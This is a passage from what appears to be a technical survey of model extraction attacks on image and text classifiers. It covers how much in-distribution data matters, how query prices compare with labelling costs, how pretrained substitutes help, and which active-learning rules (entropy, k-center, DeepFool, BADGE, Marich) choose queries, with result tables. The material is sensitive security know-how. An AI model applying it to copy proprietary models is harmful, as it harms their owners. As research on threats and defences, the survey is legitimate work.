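Rotation training improved accuracy slightly more than replacing the public labels with the target's answers did. Even without queries, a model agreed with the target on 86.29% of test images, and 130,000 queries raised this by less than two percentage points.

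### In-distribution data compared with extra queries

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much of an attack's success comes from in-distribution data, meaning inputs from the same source as the target's training data. They gave attackers known shares of that training data and drew the remaining queries from other sources. The targets included a CIFAR-10 classifier and a model for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

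On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 10% of the training data (5,000 images) obtained a copy with 79.21% accuracy, compared with 95.54% for the target. With 50% of the data, the copy reached 92.09%, and extra queries then added at most 1.4%.

An attacker with more of the training data also had more useful inputs to label, so these figures do not separate the effect of having more images from the effect of having more answers. The MixMatch experiment does separate them, because the attacker had the same 50,000 images at every query budget. The two papers also use different training methods. Jagielski and colleagues reached 86.51% with 4,000 answers and no unlabelled images, compared with 79.21% for Shafran and colleagues with 5,000 training images.

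The attacks with unrelated photographs showed that an attacker can learn from an ordinary target even with inputs nothing like its training data. Shafran and colleagues therefore also built an altered target that gives misleading answers to these out-of-distribution inputs. An attacker who sends in-distribution images still gets normal answers, but one who relies on unrelated or generated images learns the wrong labels. If an attack works on an ordinary target and fails on this one, it depended on out-of-distribution answers that a provider could corrupt. However, the alteration also lowers the target's accuracy on its own task.

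Shafran and colleagues also found that copies trained on the target's labels were no better than copies trained on the true labels. An attacker with relevant images could therefore get an equally good model by having people label them. In the final version of *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), they conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than other factors, including how the attacker chooses queries, though they found exceptions when the attacker had little data. The data-free attacks on ordinary targets are consistent with these exceptions, since an attacker who starts with no images can still gain a lot from millions of queries.

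Some in-distribution images are also more useful to an attacker than others. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (Wen, Backes and Zhang, 2024) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how much each contributed to a model's accuracy. With 1,000 queries, the highest-ranked images produced a copy with 53.77% accuracy, and the lowest-ranked images produced one with 33.29%. High-ranked images from other datasets gave no such advantage against the CIFAR-10 target. An attacker could not easily use this ranking, because computing it requires labelled data.

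### When querying is cheaper than labelling

If the target's labels are no better than true labels, an attacker who wants a working product saves money only when queries cost less than labelling. Shafran and colleagues calculate that the break-even price per query is $0.00012 for an attack with 20 million queries and $0.80 for one with 3,000.

Both totals come to $2,400. At the Amazon rate, 20 million queries cost $2,000, so the data-free attacker saves only $400. At the lowest price Google charged in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the same attack costs $10,000, more than four times the break-even total. An attack with 3,000 queries costs $0.30 at the Amazon rate and appears to save almost all of the $2,400.

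However, this comparison overstates the advantage of attacks that use few queries. Labeling the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for $2,400 costs 4.8 cents per image. At that price, someone who has the images and needs only 3,000 labels could pay people $144 for them, and the 250 labels in the MixMatch attack would cost $12. Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of labels needed whether they come from a target or from people, so it also makes it cheaper to train a model without an attack.

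These sums include only the price of labels. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to pay to train the substitute and to find a suitable design and settings for it. They consider the full cost of an attack an open question. The comparison also does not apply to an attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes, because people labelling the images would not make the same ones.

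### Expensive labels and free images

Querying can save much more money when labels require an expert. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. Their attacker took 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, sent 5,000 of them to the target, and received only labels. If a specialist charged $2 per frame, labelling those 5,000 frames would cost $10,000. A medical service may charge far more per query than Amazon did, but the attacker would save money at any price below $2.

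Raj, Swaika and colleagues also trained their copies on the frames they had not sent to the target. With randomly chosen queries, this improved accuracy for all four network designs they tried. The best copy's accuracy rose from 71.31% to 77.05%, compared with 90.16% for the target. In an earlier study, two radiologists scored 70.0% and 68.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 images. On a set of that size, the best copy classified seven more images correctly, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

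This attack is good evidence that a target's labels are valuable, but it also shows how much the right images matter. The target's developers reached 90.16% after training on only 1,255 images. The attacker used about four times as many labelled frames, plus thousands of unlabelled ones, and remained 13 points behind. The attacker's frames came from a different source, and frames from the same video tend to look alike.

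In the ImageNet experiment, the target's answers were slightly better training labels than ImageNet's own, which is another reason to query a target. That target had been trained on a billion photographs, so the finding that a target's labels are no better for training than true labels may not hold when the target was trained on far more data than the attacker can obtain. The answers also included scores, though, which may explain part of the gain.

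Researchers disagree about whether attackers can usually get suitable unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural to assume that they can, because a thief presumably has inputs to use the stolen model on. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) instead assumes that an attacker can rarely find data similar to the target's online. Availability probably varies by field. For example, ultrasound videos are public, but a bank's transaction records are not.

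### Public pre-training as prior knowledge

An attacker without in-distribution images may still have a network that someone else trained on millions of similar images. Papers often don't report this advantage. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that 29 did not state whether the substitute started from pretrained weights.

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) tests model extraction when the target's developers and the attacker can use the same public networks. The attacker sent the target 5,000 ImageNet photographs, received only labels, and trained the final layer of ViT-L/16, a large pretrained image model. When the target was also a ViT-L/16 with a newly trained final layer for CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with it on 94.28% of test images. Agreement was 73.20% when the target was built in the same way from ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

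In the first case, the attacker had to learn very little. ViT-L/16 has about 303 million parameters, but its final layer for ten classes has about 10,000. If the attacker's model and the target start from the same pretrained weights, the target is a linear classifier on features the attacker can also compute. This is close to the realizable case, for which there are theoretical guarantees of low query counts, although the attacker cannot choose the features directly.

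The gap between 94.28% and 73.20% is also partly due to the ResNet-18 target's lower accuracy. It was right on only 80.74% of test images, compared with 97.61% for the ViT-L/16 target, and its copy was more accurate than the target itself, which limits how often the two can agree. When Raj and Varma trained every layer of the targets instead, agreement on CIFAR-10 was nearly equal, at 93.96% for a ResNet-34 target and 94.01% for a small ViT. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, agreement still differed, at 41.42% for the ResNet-34 and 55.97% for the small ViT.

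Pretrained networks may also reduce the benefit of unlabelled images. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compared four semi-supervised methods with training on the labelled images alone, starting from pretrained vision models. On six datasets, including medical and satellite images, training on the labelled images alone often worked just as well. But the paper's own method, which combines labels guessed by several pretrained models, did gain from the unlabelled data. The experiments were ordinary learning tasks rather than attacks, so the results apply equally to someone who pays for labels.

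### The limit that training randomness puts on agreement

Even an attacker who has the target's own training images cannot expect a trained copy to match the target everywhere, because training varies from run to run. It starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, and the processors can also produce slightly different results.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They labelled a training set with the target's answers and trained ten copies on it. They then repeated this using the same initial weights as the target, the same order of examples, or both.

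| Inputs | Agreement with both fixed | Agreement with neither fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Fixing both sources of randomness barely improved agreement on test images, where the models still disagreed about 6.3% of the time. The only remaining difference was how the hardware carried out the calculations. Agreement was much lower on altered images, which matter most to an attacker who wants to fool the target.

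The same problem occurs outside extraction, where engineers use the term "churn" for changes in a model's predictions after retraining. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) lists initial weights, example order and hardware as causes when the training data stay the same. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that such changes can disrupt systems built around the earlier model, even when accuracy does not improve.

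An attacker who trains a copy on a fixed set of images may therefore be unable to reach 99% agreement with any number of queries. But the limit depends on the task. On images of house numbers, the MixMatch copies agreed with their target on 97.61% of test images after 4,000 queries.

Jagielski and colleagues avoided this limit for small networks by calculating the weights instead of training a copy. Their method requires a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a service that returns raw scores with high numerical precision. The attacker moves an input along a straight line and looks for points where the slope of the scores suddenly changes. At each point, one unit switches on or off. The attacker compares the slopes on either side to calculate the weights entering that unit, except for their overall sign, which takes a further step to find. The lines can run in random directions,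 so the attacker needs no relevant images.

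## How uncertainty sampling, core-set selection and related rules choose queries

An attacker with 100,000 suitable photographs and a budget of 20,000 queries has to decide which photographs to send. Most attacks of this kind choose them in rounds, using rules from pool-based active learning. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, describe the usual loop:

1. The attacker sends a random sample of the pool, called the seed set, to the target and records the labels.
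2. The attacker trains a substitute on all the answers so far.
3. The attacker runs the substitute on every input not yet sent and calculates a score from each prediction.
4. The attacker sends the k inputs with the best scores to the target, then returns to step 2.

Step 3 requires no queries because the substitute runs on the attacker's own computer. With a budget of 20,000, Pal and colleagues use 2,000 queries for the seed set, 4,000 to check the quality of the substitutes, and 1,400 in each of ten rounds. Over those rounds, the attacker scores about 900,000 of the substitute's predictions locally. However, because the scores describe the substitute, they show only indirectly where it differs from the target.

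### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling sends the inputs on which the substitute's prediction is least certain. Let pᵢ be the probability it gives to class i, with the classes ordered from most to least likely. Three scores are common:

- **Least confidence** selects the inputs with the largest 1 − p₁.
- **Margin** selects the inputs with the smallest p₁ − p₂.
- **Entropy** selects the inputs with the largest −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

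All three uncertainty measures give the same ranking when there are two classes. With more classes, the rankings can differ because the margin depends only on the two most probable classes, while entropy depends on all of them.

These rules roughly imitate the halving of the version space that lets an attacker copy a linear classifier with few queries. But a trained network is only one member of a huge version space, and a probability of 50% from that network doesn't mean that half of the others would give a different label. Uncertainty sampling therefore has no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

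The scores can also mislead, because a high probability is poor evidence that an input lies far from the boundary between classes. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, point out that tiny changes to an image can make a network give a wrong label with high confidence.

Another weakness is that the rules score each input separately, so the top k may include many near-copies of the same photograph. Querying one input at a time would avoid this, but *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) explains that this is impractical for deep networks because a single label has almost no measurable effect on the network and each new query would require a full round of training.

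### Core-set selection

Core-set selection ignores uncertainty and tries to cover the pool, so that every input lies close to one with a known label. The largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled one is the covering radius. Finding the k inputs that minimise it is NP-hard, so attackers usually use the greedy k-center rule, which repeatedly selects

u = argmaxᵢ minⱼ Δ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where i runs over the unlabelled inputs, j over those already labelled or selected, and Δ is a distance. In words, the rule takes the input farthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one. Sener and Savarese measure distances between the outputs of the network's last fully connected layer, whereas Pal and colleagues use the substitute's probability vectors.

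Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the rule avoids near-copies. However, it tends to pick outliers, such as a corrupted file in a pool of web photographs. Sener and Savarese therefore also give a slower version that may leave up to one input in 10,000 uncovered.

Sener and Savarese justify the method with a bound on the difference between the substitute's average loss on the whole pool and on the labelled inputs. If the substitute has zero loss on the labelled inputs, this difference is, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most

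δ(λₗ + λ_η L C) + √(L² ln(1/γ)/(2n)).

Here δ is the covering radius, L the largest possible loss, C the number of classes and n the size of the pool. The two λ terms are upper bounds on how fast the loss and the true class probabilities change with distance.

*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows that the bound is rarely informative when labels are deterministic, like those of a consistent target. Let D be the smallest distance between two pool inputs with different labels. The loss never exceeds L, so the bound is informative only when it is below L, which requires a radius smaller than D/C. With ten classes, every input must be less than a tenth of D from a labelled one.

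Equilbey also derives a bound without the factor C, but it still requires a radius below D. At such a radius, the attacker could already label the whole pool correctly by giving each input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and so would not need the guarantee.

Equilbey's experiments also include greedy k-medoids, which reduces the average distance instead of the largest one. Suppose 500 similar photographs lie at a distance of 1 from the nearest labelled input, and one blank image lies at a distance of 10. The k-center rule selects the blank image, while k-medoids selects one of the photographs because this reduces the total distance by almost 500 instead of 10.

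### A worked example with six photographs

Suppose the target sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. The attacker has one labelled photograph and can send two more from a pool of six. The substitute gives the labelled photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The table shows invented probabilities for the pool, with distances between probability vectors in the last column.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Truck | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Distance from the labelled photograph |
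|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.56 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.55 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| F | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.25 |

Entropy and least confidence both select A and B, for which all three classes remain plausible. The margin rule selects C and D, which are nearly tied between cat and dog. The vectors for C and D are only 0.04 apart, so the second label may add little to the first.

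The k-center rule first picks E, the photograph farthest from the labelled one. It then picks F, which is 1.25 from the labelled photograph and 1.31 from E. E and F have the two most confident predictions in the pool. If both predictions are right, the attacker learns little from the labels, but if one is wrong, neither of the other rules would have found the mistake.

The contrast between the k-center rule and entropy depends on the attacker having few labels. Once E and F are labeled, the attacker has a confident example of every class, and the largest gap is among the uncertain predictions. So the k-center rule next chooses B, which entropy also selected.

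### Distance to the decision boundary

Ducoffe and Precioso replace the substitute's probabilities with an estimate of how far each input lies from the boundary. They use DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted label. With two classes, let s(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. DeepFool treats the network as linear around x and moves the input by

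r = −s(x) ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖²,

where the gradient ∇s(x) gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. It repeats this step from the new point until the label changes. The selection rule then picks the inputs that needed the smallest total change.

Ranking inputs by estimated distance from the decision boundary can give a very different order from ranking them by confidence. An input with a score of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3 is about 0.2 from the boundary. Another with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 40 is only about 0.05 away, although its prediction is more confident.

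In the original method, the learner also adds the altered copy of each selected image to the training data, with the original's label. This is reasonable when people provide the labels, because the change is too small to affect how they label the image. In an extraction attack, the target might label the copy differently, since images altered to fool a substitute often fool the target too. Pal and colleagues query the target with only the unaltered inputs and train only on those.

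DeepFool can overestimate an input's distance to the boundary because a shorter route may exist. It also measures distance to the substitute's boundary rather than the target's. The rule scores each input separately, so it can still select near-copies. Pal and colleagues did not use it on text, where DeepFool is difficult to adapt.

### Query by committee

Query by committee trains several substitutes on the same answers and selects the inputs on which they disagree. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses five networks of different designs and tests two measures of disagreement. Consensus entropy averages the five probability vectors and takes the entropy of the result. Label disagreement has each network vote for its most likely class and takes the entropy of the votes.

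The two measures can rank photographs in opposite orders. Suppose all five networks give one photograph a 51% probability of being a cat and 49% of being a dog. The consensus entropy is almost 1 bit, but the label disagreement is zero because all five vote for "cat". For a second photograph, three networks are certain that it is a cat and two that it is a dog, so both measures are 0.97 bits. Consensus entropy therefore ranks the first photograph slightly higher, even though the networks agree on it.

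Label disagreement has a different drawback. Five votes can produce only seven entropy values, so many of the 1.2 million photographs in the pool that Jindal and colleagues used must be tied.

Query by committee is the closest of these rules to the theory. Freund and colleagues proved, under assumptions about how the target is drawn, that a committee chosen at random from the version space needs only about d log(1/ε) labels. The five networks that Jindal and colleagues trained are not such a random sample. They all started from weights trained on ImageNet and learned from the same answers, so they may make the same mistakes without disagreeing. The attacker also has to train five networks in every round.

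### Combining uncertainty with diversity

Pal and colleagues combine two of these rules to get inputs that are both uncertain and varied. Their attacker first uses DeepFool to shortlist the inputs closest to the decision boundary, with the shortlist as large as the total query budget. The k-center rule then chooses the next batch from this shortlist. With a budget of 20,000, the attacker shortlists 20,000 photographs and sends 1,400 of them as the next batch.

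The same idea works on the six photographs, with the margin in place of DeepFool. The four photographs with the smallest margins are A, B, C and D. From these, the k-center rule first selects B, which is farthest from the labelled photograph, and then C, which is farther from both than the other candidates. This avoids sending both C and D, and leaves out E and F, whose predictions are confident.

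The result depends on the length of the shortlist. A shortlist of two would give the same pair as the margin rule alone, while one containing the whole pool would give the same pair as k-center. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) adds a third filter, which keeps the inputs where the target and the substitute are expected to differ most.

BADGE, the method of *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), needs no shortlist. It represents each input by the change that its label would make to the last layer of the substitute, assuming that the predicted label is right. For class i, this vector contains the block

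gᵢ = (pᵢ − 1[i is the predicted class]) h(x),

where h(x) is the input to the last layer and the bracket equals 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. For photograph A, the three multipliers are −0.58, 0.30 and 0.28. For E, they are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.03. If h(x) has the same length for both, A's vector is about 12 times as long as E's.

BADGE then selects each input with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its vector and the nearest one already selected. Confident predictions have short vectors that lie close together near zero, so BADGE rarely selects many of them. Near-copies of an uncertain input also have similar vectors, so it is unlikely to select several at once.

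### Sampling bias

Choosing queries by uncertainty makes the labelled inputs less and less representative of the pool. Dasgupta calls this sampling bias and considers it the most fundamental difficulty in active learning. It can leave a learner with a permanent error, as in the earlier example where four groups along a line contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data.

Suppose the attacker begins with ten random inputs. There is about a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. In Dasgupta's example, the first boundary then falls inside the third group. The rule always picks the input closest to the boundary, so the next query also falls inside the third group, and the same happens in every later round. The substitute mislabels the whole second group with high confidence, so the attacker never queries it. The error therefore stays near 5%, as it did with CAL.

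The importance weights of Beygelzimer and colleagues can correct this bias only if every input has some chance of being sent. A rule that always takes the top k inputs gives the others no chance, so no weighting can correct for their absence. Adding a few random queries to each round would help. In the four-group example, 20 random queries would have a 64% chance of including at least one from the second group.

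Uncertainty sampling can also choose inputs that the substitute cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that selection rules for models that answer questions about pictures preferred groups of examples the models failed to learn, such as questions about text in an image. An extraction attacker could have the same problem if the substitute's design cannot reproduce some of the target's behaviour. The substitute's predictions on the affected inputs would stay uncertain, so the rule would keep selecting them for queries.

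### The cold-start problem

In the first rounds, the substitute has learned from so few answers that its uncertainty scores are unreliable, which researchers call the cold-start problem. But Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that uncertain inputs would be the wrong choice at small budgets even with reliable scores, because a model should first learn the typical cases.

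They show this with a model in which an easy region contains 80% of the data and a hard region contains 20%. After m₁ labels from the easy region and m₂ from the hard one, the error is

0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂).

If random sampling has supplied two labels in total, adding a few more in the easy region reduces the error about eight times as much as adding them in the hard region. After ten labels, adding them in the hard region reduces the error about 60 times as much. The hard region becomes the better choice at about 4.7 labels. Real networks need far more labels to reach this point, and an attacker has no simple way to tell when they have reached it.

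TypiClust, a rule for small budgets, represents the pool with a network trained without labels, divides it into clusters, and selects the input in the densest part of each cluster. It does not use the substitute's predictions. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) proposes another rule, ProbCover. With few labels, covering the whole pool would require a very large radius, so ProbCover fixes a small radius and selects queries that cover as many inputs as possible within it.

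Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, move gradually from covering the pool to querying uncertain inputs. They choose the labelled set S to maximise the average over the pool of

U(x) · max_{x′ ∈ S} exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/σ²),

where U(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction, g(x) represents the input as a list of numbers, and σ determines how far a labelled input's influence extends. Two adjustments produce the gradual change:

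- The learner rescales the probabilities to match how often the predictions are right on held-out labelled data. An early substitute is often wrong, so this makes its uncertainty almost the same everywhere, and the rule mainly covers the pool.
- The learner sets σ to the smallest distance between two labelled inputs. As labels accumulate, σ shrinks until each input covers little beyond itself, and the rule mainly selects uncertain inputs.

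The first adjustment uses some of the labelled data for checking, when the attacker has least to spare.

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* avoids a cold start by selecting every query in a single round, without using a substitute model to score the nodes. The attacker represents the nodes of a graph with a network that has random weights or has been trained without labels, which takes no queries. If the budget is 100, the attacker divides the nodes into 100 clusters and queries one node near the centre of each. Because the queries are all selected in advance, the attacker cannot use any of the answers to choose better ones.

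## Selection rules compared with random querying

An attacker who queries at random can send all the queries at once and train a single substitute afterwards. A selection rule usually takes several rounds of training, so it is worth using only if it produces an equally good substitute with fewer queries. To test this, researchers give both methods the same pool, query budget and substitute design, then compare how well each substitute matches the target.

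### Results on six classifiers

Pal and colleagues compared the rules on three image classifiers and three text classifiers. The image targets recognised handwritten digits, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and traffic signs. Two of the text targets classified film reviews as positive or negative, one on the MR dataset and one on IMDB, and the third sorted news stories by topic. The attacker chose queries from 100,000 ImageNet photographs or 80,000 pieces of general text, received only labels, and knew the target's design.

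The table gives the percentage agreement with the target at the smallest and largest of five budgets. The last column shows the result of sending 100,000 inputs of pure noise instead.

| Target | Queries | Random | Entropy | k-center | DeepFool | DeepFool, then k-center | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.75 | 95.40 | 20.56 |
| Digits | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 97.80 | 98.18 | 20.56 |
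| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.49 | 61.52 | 10.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 77.00 | 78.36 | 10.62 |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 72.71 | 70.79 | 45.53 |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 83.98 | 86.71 | 45.53 |
| MR reviews | 10,000 | 76.45 | 77.19 | 77.12 | – | – | 75.79 |
| MR reviews | 30,000 | 82.36 | 83.49 | 83.96 | – | – | 75.79 |
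| IMDB reviews | 10,000 | 71.67 | 73.48 | 77.67 | – | – | 53.23 |
| IMDB reviews | 30,000 | 79.23 | 82.17 | 82.90 | – | – | 53.23 |
| News topics | 10,000 | 74.51 | 75.47 | 75.87 | – | – | 35.50 |
| News topics | 30,000 | 84.20 | 87.04 | 85.96 | – | – | 35.50 |

Across all six targets and five budgets, the k-center rule beat random querying in 28 of 30 comparisons, by about two percentage points on average. Entropy beat random querying in 23, by 1.1 points on average. Six of entropy's seven losses were on images, including three of the five CIFAR-10 comparisons. The two DeepFool rules each won 13 of their 15 comparisons.

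Any single comparison is less reliable, because Pal and colleagues report one figure for each and don't say how much it varies between runs. On IMDB, agreement under random querying fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. The best rule's 1.5-point lead on CIFAR-10 at 30,000 queries is much smaller than that drop.

Interpolating between the tested budgets converts these gains into numbers of queries. To match random querying with 30,000 queries, the k-center rule would have needed about 28,000 on CIFAR-10, between 20,000 and 23,300 on four of the other targets, and 16,000 on IMDB. The IMDB figure is the least certain because random querying did worse there with 30,000 queries than with 25,000. On traffic signs, the DeepFool rule's five-point lead at 10,000 queries was equivalent to about 2,500 additional random queries.

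A typical saving was therefore about a third. Even the largest saving would be worth only $1.40 at the Amazon rate. Constructed queries, by contrast, reduced the number of queries needed for the linear classifier with 64 features by a factor of about 2,000.

On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, seeing probabilities instead of labels raised agreement more than any selection rule did. With 10,000 queries and the best rule for each target, agreement rose from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly better than random querying achieved with 30,000 labels. On digits, probabilities added 2.8 points, less than the 4.2 points that the k-center rule gained over random querying. Choosing queries in 20 smaller rounds instead of 10 added 0.9 points on digits and less than 0.1 on the other two image targets.

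Selection rules also made little difference to an attacker who wanted to fool the target. Pal and colleagues altered test images to mislead each substitute and sent them to the target. On CIFAR-10, the target misclassified 85.76% of the images made with the substitute trained on random queries, slightly more than with any of the three rules they tested. On traffic signs, all the results were between 93.3% and 93.9%. A rule helped noticeably only on digits, where the target misclassified 59.55% of the images with DeepFool selection and 49.77% with random queries.

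### A better-trained substitute leaves less to gain

Karmakar and Basu report much larger gains for Marich, which passes the pool through three filters in every round:

1. The attacker keeps the inputs on which the substitute's prediction has the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, the attacker calculates how the entropy would change if the input changed. The attacker groups the inputs by these gradients, with as many groups as there are classes, and keeps those closest to the group centres.
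3. The attacker looks up the earlier queries on which the substitute fits the target's answer worst, and sends the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

The attacker does not yet know how the target will label the candidates, so the third filter relies on the assumption that the substitute will also be wrong on inputs similar to its past mistakes.

Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random querying and the standard rules when the target returned only labels. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

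| Target | Substitute | Pool | Queries | Random | Entropy | Margin | k-center | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9 ± 5.7 | 49.4 ± 4.2 | 52.6 ± 3.6 | 47.6 ± 6.3 | 74.0 ± 6.0 |
| Digits, logistic regression | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 56.3 ± 8.0 | 81.1 ± 0.6 |
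| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Convolutional network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 40.1 ± 1.9 | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 37.2 ± 3.4 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 69.9 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 70.7 ± 0.1 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |

(The main text of the paper gives 86.83% instead of 81.06% for Marich in the second row.)

The last two rows use the same target, pool and number of queries, and differ only in the substitute. With the convolutional network, Marich beat random querying by 15 points. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, the lead was about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Random querying with the ResNet-18 also beat Marich with the convolutional network by 14 points. Karmakar and Basu left the pretrained result out of their main text to save space, although it matters most to an attacker who can download a pretrained network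 for free.

*Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, shows that the choice of substitute model can have a large effect on agreement with the target. With 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, a small network trained from scratch agreed with its target on 50.39% of test images, while a pretrained ResNet-18 agreed with the same target on 81.31%. None of the selection rules in this section improves on random querying by nearly that much on CIFAR-10.

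Researchers outside model extraction had already found that better training reduces the benefit of active learning. Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, reimplemented several recent methods for image classification. The results depended heavily on training details such as data augmentation, and the methods barely outperformed random sampling. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, found that gains over random sampling appeared only under particular experimental conditions. When they tuned and regularised the networks properly, every method improved, including random sampling, and the differences became negligible.

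Later comparisons were slightly more favourable to selection, but found that no rule always wins. In *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022), the best rules scored about one to three percentage points above random sampling on CIFAR images, and others scored below it. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that most methods did worse than random sampling on at least one dataset. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) concludes that no newer method decisively beats entropy and that some do not consistently beat random sampling.

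These tests use ordinary datasets labelled by people. An extraction target, by contrast, labels every input consistently and may itself be a neural network, which could make its boundaries easier for a substitute to learn. But Pal and colleagues measured average gains of one to two points, similar to those in the general tests.

### Original, similar and generated images

The value of selection also depends on what is in the pool. Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, one for every combination of three substitute designs, three pools, five budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The pools each held 45,000 images: CIFAR-10's own training images, similar photographs from a dataset called CINIC-10, or pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. The target returned only labels. The attacker either queried at random or used one of three methods:

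- **Active learning.** DeepFool shortlists twice as many images as the round needs, and the k-center rule picks half of them.
- **Adversarial augmentation.** The attacker picks half the round's images at random. The other half are copies of these that DeepFool has altered just enough to change the substitute's prediction.
- **Both.** The attacker chooses the unaltered half by active learning, then adds the altered copies.

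The next table compares random querying with the best of the three methods. The target is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and the substitute is a pretrained ResNet-18. Figures are percentages of test images on which the substitute and the target agreed.

| Queries | Original: random | Original: best | Similar: random | Similar: best | Generated: random | Generated: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
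| 1,000 | 82.50 | 84.23 | 71.49 | 71.99 | 66.32 | 68.24 |
| 5,000 | 88.54 | 89.20 | 82.24 | 83.03 | 69.52 | 74.20 |
| 10,000 | 91.01 | 91.93 | 84.69 | 85.95 | 73.40 | 78.55 |
| 20,000 | 92.40 | 92.89 | 87.52 | 88.69 | 76.19 | 78.79 |

Selection rules raised agreement by up to five points with generated images, but by less than two with real ones. Small gains can still save many queries when agreement is rising slowly. With 10,000 original images, the best method did about as well as random querying would have done with 16,000, or about 14,000 in the case of similar images. These estimates are optimistic because the best of three methods will look better than random querying partly by luck.

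Most generated images seem to have been too easy. After only 1,000 queries, the copies correctly labelled at least 93% of unseen generated images, but only about 66% of real test images. A random sample of generated images therefore contains many that the copy could already label correctly, which a rule favouring images near the boundary can avoid. A copy trained on 10,000 chosen images agreed with the target slightly more often than one trained on all 45,000 (78.55% compared with 77.28%).

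However, no selection rule made up for a poor pool. The copy trained on 1,000 randomly chosen original images outperformed every copy in the generated-image columns. At 10,000 queries, replacing generated images with similar photographs raised agreement by 11 points without any selection, about twice the gain from the best rule.

A network usually makes few mistakes on its own training images, so an attacker who queries the target with those images has few mistakes to learn from, whichever ones the selection rule picks. With 45,000 of these images, a ResNet-34 substitute gave the target's label on 98.44% of the test images that the target classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the target got wrong.

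Oliynyk and colleagues report results for the individual methods on generated images. This table shows the change in agreement compared with random querying, averaged over all three targets.

| Queries | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.4 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 5,000 | +0.3 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | +4.5 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| 20,000 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

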